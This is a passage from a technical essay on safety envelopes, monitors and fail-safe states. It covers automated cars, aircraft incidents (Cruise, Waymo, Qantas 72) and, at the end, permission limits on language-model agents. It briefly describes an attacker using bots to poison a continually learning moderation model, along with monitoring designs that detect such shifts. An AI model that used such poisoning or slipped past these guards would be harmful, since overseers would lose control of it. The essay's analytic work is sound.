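| Program failed to solve the planning problem | 14 | No |
| Another vehicle drove off the mapped road | 7 | No |

More than half of the interventions would have been false. One false intervention would have slowed the car from 13.6 to 8.9 metres per second in under two seconds. But the low overall rate of interventions supports Pek's view that the method is not overly conservative. The largest group of false interventions arose because the software had no right-of-way rules, so it assumed that oncoming vehicles might turn across the car's path. Engineers can fix this by adding the rules. Each traffic rule removes some behaviour from the prediction, so leaving a rule out of the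 envelope's definition makes the car too cautious, not unsafe.

The opposite error occurs when people break a rule that the software expects them to obey. In one recording, a pedestrian looking at his phone walked into the road. The method's legal rules do not allow pedestrians to cross in front of a passing car, so it would normally have predicted that he would stay on the pavement. Pek removed that rule for this pedestrian before running the test, and the car then slowed in time. He suggests that a separate program could decide when to drop a rule. Like RSS, the method therefore guarantees that the car will not cause a collision, but not that it will avoid one that somebody else causes.

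Pek also asked 31 people to try an adaptive cruise control in a driving simulator, with and without fail-safe planning. They felt significantly safer with it in four of five scenes and more comfortable in three. The comparison was not entirely fair, because only the version with fail-safe planning received information about cars cutting in.

### When the model is wrong

A computed envelope is only as accurate as its model. Suppose the road in front of the wall is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, although the envelope assumes 5. At 20 metres per second, the filter lets the car come within 40 metres of the wall before it applies full braking. The car needs 50 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at √(20² − 2 × 4 × 40), or about 9 metres per second (32 km/h).

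Engineers can guard against this by adding an uncertain term to the model and requiring the envelope to hold for every value the term might take. If they allow for braking as weak as 4 metres per second squared, the car must keep 50 metres away at that speed, which is 10 metres more than it needs on a dry road. The algorithm finds the best envelope for the model but cannot reduce the model's uncertainty.

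### Learned safe sets

Researchers have tried to overcome the growth in computation by replacing the grid with a neural network trained to estimate the value of each state. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports tests on problems with up to 80 variables, far more than any grid can handle.

However, the network makes errors. An estimate that is too low excludes a safe state from the envelope, while one that is too high may include a state from which the system will crash. Some methods find a limit on the network's error and shrink the whole envelope by that amount. In the example of the car and the wall, if the network overestimated h by 5 metres in one rare situation, the car would have to keep an extra 5 metres from the wall in every situation.

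*ConDR* instead trains the network so that its remaining errors tend to be on the cautious side. In its tests, this gave a smaller forbidden region and fewer collisions. Jang and Xiao did something similar for a network that receives the obstacle layout as an input, so nobody has to repeat the calculation when the obstacles move. Such a network has to cover many layouts, and dangerous errors can go unnoticed in rare ones. In tests on a ten-variable model of a four-rotor drone, their method led to markedly fewer collisions than the alternatives they tested.

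Checking a learned envelope can remove most of it. In *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025), a standard network's safe set often shrank to nothing when the researchers corrected its errors. An empty safe set permits no states, which is the extreme case of the objection that envelopes are too restrictive. A network with a different structure kept verified safe sets of size 0.76 for a simple wheeled vehicle and 0.63 for a robot arm, both somewhat smaller than the true sets.

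Other researchers accept a weaker guarantee. In one comparison, the safe set learned by the gradient-free method passed verification over the whole range of states examined. But the test established only that the rate of safety violations was at most 1%, with a one-in-ten-billion chance of error. A system that fails from one starting state in a hundred would be unacceptable in a car or an aircraft.

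Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, try to limit the loss with a two-stage method. It first computes a coarse, cautious safe set with a probabilistic guarantee. During operation, it examines the area around the current state more closely and restores safe regions that the first stage excluded. In simulated drone races, this raised the share of runs that reached their goal within the safety limits.

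Engineers may have no reliable model of the system. *Data-Driven Reachability of Nonlinear Lipschitz Systems via Koopman Operator Embeddings* (Naderi, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to use recordings of a system's past behaviour to compute the states it could reach. The paper proves that the result contains every state the system can reach, provided that the noise stays within known limits and similar situations lead to similar outcomes. If every possible situation is within a distance δ of a recorded one, and outcomes differ by at most L times the difference between situations, relying on the nearest recording adds an error of at most Lδ. More data make δ smaller, which makes the envelope less restrictive.

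Naderi and colleagues give no percentages, but their plots for a simulated chemical reactor and a small robot car show clearly tighter sets than earlier methods produced, especially for predictions far ahead. They estimate L and δ from the recordings, so the guarantee fails if the system can change more abruptly than the data suggest.

Data can also narrow the range of behavior that an autonomous car must plan for from other drivers. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, record how a nearby car accelerates, brakes and steers, and draw an ellipse around everything observed so far. Their software treats the ellipse as the limit of what the car will do, and enlarges it when the car does something new. Simulations and experiments with real vehicles showed more efficient and comfortable driving without a loss of safety.

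The possible gain is large. After braking for two seconds at 8 metres per second squared, a car would be 16 metres behind where it would have been at constant speed. If the software assumes that the car will brake at no more than 3, the distance falls to 6 metres, a saving of 10. But Yang and colleagues note that the worst-case guarantee holds only if the starting data include the hardest manoeuvres the other car could make. The ellipse never shrinks, so including those manoeuvres from the start would leave no gain. The 10-metre saving depends on assuming that a driver who has braked gently so far will not suddenly brake hard.

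## Can the limits change with the situation?

Limits can change with the situation, so a car on a dry, flat road need not keep the following distance required on an icy hill. But some component then has to determine which limit applies. If it makes a mistake, the car obeys a limit that engineers proved safe for other conditions.

### Limits that people adjust slowly

Manheim proposed adjustable limits as a substitute for human approval of each decision. People often use an AI because it acts faster than they can, so having a person approve every action removes much of its value. Without any human involvement, however, an AI may carry on as before when its surroundings have changed. Manheim compares three kinds of limit:

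- A *provable limit*, such as the RSS following distance, comes from a model of how the system behaves.
- A *fixed heuristic limit*, such as the market circuit breaker, is a rule of thumb that needs no model. Even with a cap on price movements, trading programs can still set off a rapid one to profit from other traders' reactions, a tactic called momentum ignition.
- A *dynamic safety envelope* changes with conditions. Software watches for changes, people or other programs adjust the limits when necessary, and the AI acts at full speed within the limits in force.

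Manheim illustrates the dynamic envelope with a program that bans accounts for spreading automated propaganda and keeps learning from live data. An attacker could run bots that deserve a ban but whose messages train the program to ban other accounts the attacker chooses. A statistical test could detect a sudden change in the bots' behaviour. The program would then stop, or leave the new data out of its training until someone had reviewed them. The reviewer could take time to check whether other data showed the same shift, which would suggest a general trend rather than an attack. The envelope could also restrict which types of account the program may suspend without review.

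In 2018 Manheim knew of no system of this kind, and he did not build one. His paper does not include a method for calculating the limits or a test of how well people would adjust them. He presents the idea as a stopgap that could make AI somewhat safer where nobody can prove a limit. He also suggests that a regulator or industry body could set the envelope, so that the company running the AI would not control its own limits.

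People can adjust the limits when a danger develops over hours or days. But a car that drives onto ice needs a new limit within seconds, so software has to choose it.

### Small regions with separate proofs

Car makers define an *operational design domain*, the conditions of place, weather, speed and traffic in which an automated car is meant to work. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing this domain into many small regions, which they call micro operational design domains. One region might cover dry, flat motorways at 54 to 56 miles per hour, and another might cover steep hills with ice. Engineers work out the worst case within each region and prove a safe following distance for it. The distances from 1.4 to 727.2 metres given earlier come from such a division.

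The proof for a region holds only while the car is in that region, and the car can never confirm this with complete certainty. Koopman and colleagues deliberately keep this uncertainty out of the distance formula. If engineers put probabilities into the formula, it would give a probable distance, and they would lose the proof. With separate regions, they can prove the distance, and the remaining uncertainty is whether the car has selected the right region.

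Koopman and colleagues would split a region only if the split allows a noticeably shorter gap in a common situation and the car can tell the two parts apart. A car might have to test its brakes occasionally to find out which region it is in. Rare conditions can share one large region with cautious limits, because a car should drive slowly on an icy hill whatever the exact slope. If the car is outside the whole domain, it enters a defensive region, where it usually stops.

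This division also lets manufacturers start cautiously. A first version of the car could stay below 20 km/h in a wide range of conditions, since at that speed it can stop quickly and rarely kills a pedestrian it hits. Engineers could then add faster regions one at a time, each with its own proof and a physical test of its worst case.

### Choosing the region

A program in the car switches from one region to another as the evidence changes. Koopman and colleagues want this program to use prior expectations as well as direct observations. If the temperature is below freezing and it has rained recently, the car should switch to a region that allows for patches of ice, even if its sensors have not detected any. In near-freezing weather, it should slow down before it reaches a bridge, because bridges freeze before the rest of the road.

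Their other example is a street lined with parked cars. In the middle of the night a child is unlikely to run out, so the car may drive at a normal speed. If children are nearby, it should choose a more cautious region. If a ball rolls into the road, it should slow to a crawl, because a child may well be chasing it.

Bayes' rule shows why a ball should make such a difference:

P(child | ball) = P(ball | child) × P(child) / P(ball)

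Suppose the chance of a child running out in the next few seconds is 1 in 100,000. Suppose also that a ball comes first in half of those cases, and that a ball appears 1 time in 50,000 when no child follows. The chance of both a ball and a child is then 5 in a million, and the chance of a ball with or without a child is about 25 in a million. Once a ball appears, the chance of a child is therefore about one in five, or 20,000 times what it was before.

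These numbers are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain. Koopman and colleagues leave the mathematics of moving between regions to future work, so they do not specify how likely a child must be before the car slows down.

### Assessing risk during operation

Researchers at several institutes of Fraunhofer, a German organisation for applied research, want machines to assess risk continuously instead of choosing from a list of regions. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) divides the task into estimating how dangerous the present situation is and estimating what the machine can currently do about it. The machine could use these estimates during the journey to adjust the numbers in the RSS formula that designers would otherwise fix in advance.

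A risk assessment can use knowledge that a distance formula leaves out, such as how road users respond to one another. Schneider and colleagues describe a system that combines road layout, weather, lighting and traffic rules in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. *Resilience Revisited* (Trapp, 2025) shows how the risk of one fault varies with the situation. Car makers grade hazards from A to D by how often the situation arises, how well people can control the outcome and how severe the injuries would be. Unintended acceleration is graded C when the car is stopping at a pedestrian crossing, but only B on a motorway. Engineers normally design for the C everywhere. A car that could reliably recognise its situation might keep driving on the motorway with some faults that would force it to stop in town.

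Capability assessment is easier to build with conventional methods. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a hay baler that controls the speed and steering of the tractor pulling it. The two machines may come from different manufacturers, so the baler's designers do not know how reliable the tractor's controls will be. Each machine therefore carries a certificate listing what it guarantees and under which conditions. When a farmer connects them, software compares the certificates and can set a maximum speed based on the result. Safety experts have checked every combination in advance, so the software only has to identify which one applies.

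Evidence that risk assessment works in practice comes mainly from warehouses. In 2023 Fraunhofer reported that its method worked very well there, and that Hitachi planned to use it in driverless forklifts. A forklift can estimate how likely a worker is to step into its path, based on the worker's current task or how people have moved at that spot before, and brake only when the risk is high enough. Fraunhofer was still adapting the method to road traffic, where people's movements are harder to predict.

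Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a related design, an "AI Safety Envelope" of protective checks around a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Fraunhofer IKS tested it with a simulated robot arm that had to move a workpiece while a person entered its workspace. In 10,000 simulated scenarios, each check made the robot safer, and all of them together worked better than any single check. The envelope also intervened in some scenarios that the AI would have completed safely without it. Fraunhofer IKS considers the resulting loss of productivity acceptable but gives no rates, so the size of the loss is unclear.

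### A guard and a counter-player

In *Safety-Counter-Player*, Trapp, Herd and Frank (2025) answer the objection that envelopes are too restrictive by making one component responsible only for safety. This component, the *safety-player*, intervenes only when absolutely necessary to prevent harm. A second component, the *counter-player*, drives the car usefully and comfortably, and tries to avoid situations in which the safety-player would have to intervene.

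The safety argument does not depend on the counter-player, which is outside the safety-critical path. The counter-player can therefore use AI, messages from other vehicles and data from the internet, none of which engineers could easily include in a guard. The guard also sends it an alertness value between 0 and 1. As this value rises, the counter-player can change its plan early, for example by easing off the accelerator, to avoid an emergency stop.

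Trapp illustrates the gain with a braking distance that falls from 24.1 to 9.6 metres. He gives no speed or braking rate for these figures, but both agree with the standard formula v²/(2a) for a car travelling at 50 km/h:

- Braking at 4 metres per second squared, which passengers find tolerable, takes 13.9²/(2 × 4) = 24.1 metres.
- Braking at 10 metres per second squared, about the most that good tyres can achieve on a dry road, takes 13.9²/(2 × 10) = 9.6 metres.

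On this reading, the figures show how late the guard can intervene if it ignores comfort. They are not test results, and they leave out the guard's reaction time. A reaction time of half a second would add 6.9 metres to each. The extra 14.5 metres come from a change in the guard's purpose, not from better braking. Trapp argues that conventional guards mix safety with comfort, and so block manoeuvres that are uncomfortable but safe.

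The separation is sensible, much like the F-16's ground-collision system, which waits until after an alert pilot would have pulled up. But it works only if the guard rarely has to intervene. An emergency stop at the physical limit can injure passengers or cause a collision from behind, and each stop is another chance for the guard to fail. Trapp accepts that the counter-player must still be highly reliable, although it does not have to meet the same standard of proof as the guard.

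### Letting the guard use machine learning

Better information can also make a guard less cautious. Safety standards normally bar a guard from using machine learning outputs, because an error in those outputs could disable the protection. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which a guard may use some of them.

This work builds on Perception Simplex, an earlier design that applies the Simplex architecture to a car's perception. A driving network detects obstacles and steers. A simpler program, the guard, also detects obstacles using lidar, and engineers can calculate how tall an object must be at a given distance to guarantee that the guard detects it. If the network misses a dangerous obstacle, the guard stops the car. But the guard has no information about lanes, so it may also stop the car for an obstacle beside its path.

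In the new design, the guard gets the lane positions from the network. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator without braking for one in the next lane, and ignores anything farther away. Bansal and colleagues allow this because lane detection and obstacle detection do not use each other's results, so a missed obstacle cannot corrupt the lane information the guard relies on. They do not allow the guard to use anything that the network's obstacle detector also uses, since one error could then make both wrong.

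They tested the design in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each case. In every run they made the network miss a stationary obstacle:

| Design | Collisions, obstacle in own lane | Routes finished, obstacle in own lane | Routes finished, obstacle in next lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Guard with lane information | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

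No design hit the obstacle in the next lane. The lane information prevented most of the needless stops, but the runs that finished still took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 for the network alone.

The guard can also send information to the driving software. When it rejects a plan, it reports the obstacle so the planner can look for another route. In a separate simulator with a different planner, the car finished 29 of 39 routes this way despite an obstacle in its own lane. Bansal and colleagues have not yet tested communication in both directions in one car.

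The guarantee covers a car that fails to detect a stationary obstacle while its sensors and lane detection work correctly. Bansal and colleagues argue that assuming correct lane detection adds little risk, because a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway. But the new guard is somewhat worse than the old one when obstacle detection and lane detection both fail. If each error has a 50% chance of spreading to any component that uses it, then by their formulas a double failure leads to a dangerous action 50% of the time with the old guard, 62.5% with the new one and 75% with no guard.

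How much this matters depends on how often the obstacle detector and the lane detector fail together. In the simulated car, one network produces both results from the same camera and lidar data. Neither result feeds into the other, but glare or snow could spoil both at once, which is the reason Bloomfield and Rushby gave for not treating two AI systems as independent. The proof shows that an error cannot pass from the obstacle detector to the lane detector, but not that the two rarely fail at the same time.

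### When the wrong limit applies

If a system can change its limits, it can also fail by choosing the wrong ones. Suppose two cars are travelling at 90 km/h, and the rear car has selected the region in which it can brake at 0.6 g. It keeps the 40.5-metre gap required for that region. If its tyres are on a slippery strip where it can brake at only 0.3 g, and the front car brakes to a stop at 1 g on a cleared track, the rear car hits it at about 67 km/h. The proof for the selected region is still correct, but it doesn't cover this collision because it assumes the rear car can brake at 0.6 g.

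When the proofs are sound, a crash of this kind requires both a wrong choice and an emergency that exposes it:

P(crash) = P(wrong region) × P(emergency | wrong region)

Suppose the car selects the wrong region on one journey in 1,000, and the car in front stops very hard on one journey in 1,000. If the two were unrelated, the car would crash once in a million journeys. But the ice that the selector missed may also make the front car slide into something and stop abruptly. If that happens on one in 20 of the journeys with undetected ice, the rate rises to one crash in 20,000 journeys.

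Even a correct choice of limits can come too late. A car that is 40.5 metres behind another needs a gap of 338.2 metres when it reaches a stretch where it can brake at only 0.1 g. The car would take about a minute to open that gap if it dropped back at 5 metres per second, although it would need less room at the lower speed. The limits in each region must therefore let the car enter the next region safely, which is why Koopman and colleagues want it to slow down before the bridge.

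Engineers can avoid part of the problem by letting doubtful information tighten a limit but never loosen it. Hasan, Shakeri and Westphal apply this rule in *Leveraging External Hazard Data to Safeguard Automated Driving System* to hazard warnings that a car receives by radio. A warning can make the car slow down gently, but only the car's own sensors can trigger an emergency manoeuvre. If a car travelling at 130 km/h detects an obstacle 150 metres ahead, it has to brake at about 4.3 metres per second squared to stop in time. If a warning has already slowed it to 90 km/h, about 2.1 is enough. A false warning makes the trip slower, but a car that misses a warning is no worse off than if it had no warning system.

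This rule makes unreliable data useful, but it does not answer the objection that envelopes are too restrictive. Allowing a shorter gap on a dry road means loosening a limit, and only reliable information can justify that. Synergistic Simplex uses lane detection to loosen a limit, so its guarantee depends on the assumption that the lane detection is correct.

Showing that a selector is reliable takes a lot of data, because its errors may be concentrated in a few situations. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) therefore estimates a component's reliability separately for each situation. Suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 10% in heavy rain, and it rains heavily 5% of the time. Its overall miss rate of 1.45% looks acceptable, but the rate in heavy rain is almost seven times that. When the weather is uncertain, the method divides each observation among the possible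 situations according to how likely each one is.

Dividing a car's operating conditions into more situations leaves less evidence for each one. Herd and colleagues measure the remaining uncertainty as W/(n + W), where n is the number of observations and W is usually 2 for a result that is either right or wrong. With 98 observations, the uncertainty is 2%. If rain, wind and time of day split them evenly into eight situations, each has about 12 observations and an uncertainty of 14%. Narrower situations make the car less restricted, but they make it harder to show that its perception works in each one.

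Industry has not yet settled even the larger domains that these regions would divide. Experts at a 2024 seminar, which Koopman and Trapp helped to organise, called the lack of specification and consistency in operational design domains a critical issue. Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, reporting on the seminar in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, add that the field needs a common view of how much risk to accept when a car leaves its domain.

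Schneider and colleagues concede that parts of their risk assessment may never meet the standards for safety-critical software. They therefore make a conventional last layer of defence responsible for safety, and hope that the layers around it work well enough that it is rarely needed. But the last layer needs a suitable limit too. If it is set for braking at 10 metres per second squared, a car travelling at 50 km/h can come within 9.6 metres of an obstacle before braking. On packed snow, where the car might manage only 2 metres per second squared, it needs 48 metres to stop. If the limit is always set for snow, the car loses most of the freedom that the design was meant to give it. If the limit changes with the road, engineers again face the problem of measuring grip before the car brakes.

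## What if stopping is not safe?

Every fail-safe design needs a safe state, and the two objections to envelopes apply to safe states too. Engineers may find it hard to define a state that is safe in all circumstances, and a machine that enters it unnecessarily is less useful. A train can usually stop where it is, but a robotaxi that stops may block a fire engine, an airliner cannot stop in the air, and a software agent that stops midway through a task may leave the work worse than before.

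Makers of automated cars call their safe state a *minimal risk condition*. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the name is misleading. The industry's standard defines it only as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be the lowest possible.

### Cruise: pulling over with a person under the car

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman on a crossing and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi began to brake a quarter of a second before the impact, hit her at about 30 km/h and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later it set off again to pull over, and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

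The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the cause in an analysis released by Cruise (2024). It found that the car's software had an inaccurate position for the woman and therefore recorded a side impact. After a side impact, the car was programmed to move to the outermost lane and stop. It was already in that lane, but a map error kept the software from accepting the spot as a stopping place. One of the cameras showed the woman's legs the whole time.

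Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the company programmed the car to move after some collisions to reduce both danger and disruption. The software chose between pulling over and staying still according to who was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. After a minor scrape, leaving the traffic lane is usually sensible. Koopman suggests that heavy criticism of earlier robotaxis for stopping and blocking streets may also have influenced the design.

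Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. The car carried out its fail-safe manoeuvre as programmed, in a situation where the manoeuvre was dangerous. A much cruder safeguard stopped the car, using only wheel speeds and without needing a correct picture of the scene. The woman's body resisted the car's movement, one wheel turned at a different rate from the others, and the car entered a degraded mode and halted. Without this, according to Koopman, it might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

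California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and the company paused its whole driverless fleet two days later. It recalled the software in 950 vehicles and issued an update that would have kept the car still in this crash. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven roughly five million miles by then. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance is between 5% and 39%, so road testing on that scale could easily have missed the problem.

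### Waymo: waiting at dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity and disabled many traffic lights. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several driverless Waymo taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes send a request for confirmation that its choice was safe. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of them waited in traffic for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks out of caution when it had few cars on the road, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

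Such a system can fail suddenly. Suppose ten people answer requests and each request takes 30 seconds, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day, five requests arrive each minute and few cars wait. If a power cut raises the number to 25, the backlog grows by five a minute. After 20 minutes, 100 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait five minutes, even though the staff can handle four times the normal demand.

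Stopping to ask is a reasonable safe state for one car with an unusual problem, but it works badly when a single cause gives hundreds of cars the same problem. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, stopped robotaxis also blocked one another. To clear the street, an operator might have to move the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

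Waymo paused its service, had the cars pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It then began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively, and promised to revise its emergency procedures. This information loosens a limit on the cars, so they now depend on it being correct. Waymo did not state how many cars had waited or for how long, and the 7,000 successful crossings alone are not enough to calculate a failure rate.

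### Qantas flight 72: a false alarm in an aircraft that cannot stop

A wing stalls if its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, is too large. The flight computers of an Airbus A330 therefore push the nose down when this angle gets too high. On 7 October 2008, they did so on a Qantas flight from Singapore to Perth that was cruising normally at 37,000 feet.

The aircraft had three units that supplied the angle of attack, and one began to send false readings in short spikes. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, sets out how the computers handled such readings:

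1. They compared the three values 25 times a second. If one differed too much from the middle value for more than a second, they rejected that unit for the rest of the flight.
2. To control the aircraft, they normally used the average of units 1 and 2. If either of these differed too much from the middle value, even briefly, they used the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
3. After 1.2 seconds they took a new average of units 1 and 2, without first comparing it with unit 3.

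On flight 72, a second spike from unit 1 arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended. Unit 1 gave 50.6 degrees and unit 2 gave the correct 2.3, so the computers used an average of about 26. They moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 10 degrees to lower the nose. For about 1.8 seconds the pilots' controls had no effect. The dive threw people who were not wearing seat belts against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes later.

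The middle of the three values would have been 2.3, and the aircraft would have flown on. Airbus had a good reason for not using the middle value. Sensors 2 and 3 sit close together on the right of the fuselage, and both can be wrong when the aircraft slips sideways, which makes the middle value wrong too. For this reason, an earlier version of the software had rejected the only correct sensor during a test flight in December 1991. Airbus introduced the new problem when it corrected that one, because the correction included the 1.2-second rule.

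The designers believed that no fault in a single unit could cause a dive. They had calculated that two units would fail together less than once in a billion flight hours. The supplier's list of ways a unit could fail did not include repeated spikes. In service, the dive occurred once in about 28 million flight hours. One event is weak evidence for a rate, but this rate is about 36 times the designers' target. It was still within the certification limit for this class of harm, because the ATSB judged that the fault was very unlikely to have destroyed the aircraft.

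Within eight days Airbus issued a procedure for switching off a faulty unit. When the same fault appeared on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew followed an updated version of the procedure 28 seconds later, and the aircraft did not dive. Airbus later removed the 1.2-second rule and added a check that rejects a unit whose readings oscillate.

### How often will a monitor stop for nothing?

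A monitor that is right almost every time can still stop a machine often, because it makes so many checks. If it checks n times an hour and gives a false alarm with probability p at each check, then

average time between false stops = 1 / (n × p)

A machine that runs ten checks a second runs 36,000 an hour. If one check in 100,000 gives a false alarm, the machine stops needlessly about once every three hours. If real danger arises once in a million checks, about ten stops in eleven are needless.

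Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence, but the monitor then misses more real dangers. Suppose it turns its measurements into a danger score. Random errors spread the score along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0 in safe conditions and 6 in dangerous ones. The monitor stops the car when the score passes a threshold:

| Threshold | False alarms per 100,000 checks | Time between false stops, one car | Time between false stops, 1,000 cars | Dangers missed at a single check |
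|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 100 | 100 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 0.2% |
| 4.3 | 1 | 2.8 hours | 10 seconds | 4% |
| 5.2 | 0.01 | 12 days | 17 minutes | 21% |

No threshold makes both errors rare with this sensor, but a better sensor can make them rare. If the average score in dangerous conditions were 8 instead of 6, the highest threshold would miss only 0.3% of dangers.

Engineers can also make the monitor wait for a second alarm before it acts. Glare or a dirty lens usually lasts longer than a tenth of a second, so one false alarm is often followed by another. If half of all false alarms continue into the next check, this rule only lengthens the time between false stops from 2.8 to 5.6 hours. If false alarms were independent, two in a row would occur only once in 10 billion checks, or about once in 32 years. Waiting for another check also means that a car at 90 km/h travels 2.5 metres further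 before the monitor acts. The A330's computers waited a second before they rejected a unit, which avoided rejecting good units over brief disturbances, but the spike that caused the first dive lasted less than a second.

Cruise acknowledged in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* for a later recall that needless braking poses a risk to vehicles behind. A very sensitive monitor may therefore prevent some collisions and cause others.

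### Keeping the machine running after a failure

The main reply for aircraft is fail-operational design, in which backup parts take over from failed ones. The A330 has five flight control computers, three primary and two secondary. Each contains two separate channels, one that calculates commands and one that checks them. The primary and secondary computers use different hardware and software, and different teams wrote the software for the two channels. Airbus installed the computers in different places so that a single event could not destroy them all.

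This protects well against broken parts and programming mistakes. It did not prevent the dives, because the teams had worked from the same specification, which contained the flawed rule. After the first dive, the checking channels detected a discrepancy and control passed to another primary computer. That computer applied the same rule to the same false data, and the aircraft dived again. A plant's independent safety function avoids this weakness only if it has its own instruments and logic.

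Shared causes of failure greatly reduce the benefit of backup units. Suppose a unit fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures are independent, two units fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If one failure in a hundred affects both units, they fail together about once in 10 million hours, a thousand times as often.

Using three units instead of one also means about three times as many failures to repair, and engineers have to design and test the logic that chooses between them. The ATSB lists extra checks that would have prevented the dives, such as a limit on how fast a reading may change, but notes that each added feature uses computing power and may introduce new faults. A driverless car needs less backup equipment than an airliner because it only has to keep steering and braking until it reaches a suitable place to stop, but it still needs backup brakes, steering, power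 and sensing.

### Responses short of a full stop

A machine can respond in steps. It can slow down, turn off some functions, hand control to a person, and stop only if none of these is enough. A false alarm does less harm when the response is milder, so the machine can act on weaker evidence.

Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h cuts a car's braking distance by almost two thirds and adds about five seconds to a 100-metre stretch. A sensitive monitor that checks ten times a second and gives one false alarm in 10,000 checks would raise 3.6 false alarms an hour. If the car slowed down for 100 metres after each one, it would lose about 17 seconds an hour. If it stopped each time and waited three minutes for remote staff, it would lose almost 11 minutes. Slowing down may not be enough, so the car still needs an emergency stop.

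Airbus aircraft lose functions in steps called control laws. Normal law includes all the protections, alternate law has fewer, and direct law leaves the most to the pilots. During the second dive the A330 dropped to alternate law, which switched off its stall protection. A separate correction for high-speed flight remained, and the elevators moved by about 6 degrees instead of 10. The aircraft dived less steeply because it had lost a safety function. The same loss would have made it less safe on a flight with correct sensors and a real danger of stalling.

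Handing over to a person takes time and requires the right information. The Qantas crew had two minutes between the first false data and the first dive. They could have prevented the dive by switching off the faulty unit, but the stream of warnings on their screens did not include an instruction to do so. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already moving. Waymo's cars did wait for remote staff, but the staff received too many requests.

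Every additional response also adds transitions that engineers must check. Four modes can have up to 12 direct transitions between them. The flaw in the A330 was in one such transition, from the stored value back to live readings. The ATSB recommends that designers of safety-critical functions examine the effect of different inputs in every mode, especially during changes between modes.

### Choosing a safe state for the situation

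Designers can also let the safe state depend on the circumstances. The A330's stall protection acts at once at cruising height, but below 500 feet it waits until the reading has been too high for two seconds. The computers reject a unit after one second of false data, so this fault could not have triggered the stall protection near the ground. The delay also makes the protection act later in a real emergency at low height. Switching between the two responses is fairly dependable because it requires only a measurement of the aircraft's height.

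Cruise's software had a harder choice to make, because it had to work out what kind of collision had occurred. A more cautious rule would allow for doubt. Let q be the probability that someone is under the car, M the harm of moving if so, and F the harm of staying in the lane. The car should stay still if

q × M > F

If moving with a person underneath is 1,000 times as harmful as blocking a city lane for a few minutes, the car should stay unless the probability that someone is there is below 0.1%. On a fast, unlit motorway, where other vehicles may hit a stationary car, moving with a person underneath might be only 20 times as harmful as staying, and the limit would rise to 5%. The rule is simple, but engineers would struggle to justify their estimates of the probability or of either harm, and a system that has lost track of a pedestrian may confidently report a low probability.

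Koopman recommends a rule that depends less on perception. After a collision, the car should not move until the position of every nearby pedestrian is certain, including anyone who may be underneath, and a brief wait for remote staff is justified even if it blocks traffic. This seems the better default for city streets. Cruise's software detected the collision but misjudged its type, so this rule would have prevented the dragging. Cars that have hit nothing could still pull out of the way, as Waymo's eventually did. The drawback is that many minor scrapes would block a lane, and the operator would need enough staff to answer quickly even when many cars call at once.

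## What do limits on language-model agents cover, and what do they cost?

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as functions that read an inbox, change a booking or send money. Engineers limit the calls it may make, since it has no position or speed to limit. These limits can be exact, and a separate program can enforce them, but they do not cover what the agent writes in its replies. In tests, agents under such limits have lost anywhere from almost none to most of their useful work, depending mainly on how well the permissions fit the job.

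### What takes the place of position and speed

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, define an envelope for agents in regulated companies. It has five parts: the permitted actions Π, the subject areas Σ, the safety properties Φ, the regulations Γ and the level of autonomy Λ. An agent that takes action a in state s stays inside the envelope if

a ∈ Π, domain(s) ⊆ Σ, and every property in Φ and every rule in Γ holds

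Their example is an agent that looks for money laundering. It may flag a transaction, file two kinds of official report or escalate a case, but it may not approve a loan or make a trade. It must never tell customers that it has reported them. Its level of autonomy lets it act alone within these limits, provided it escalates when unsure.

Engineers can restrict an agent's actions in several ways:

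- *Tool permissions* list the tools that the agent may call at all.
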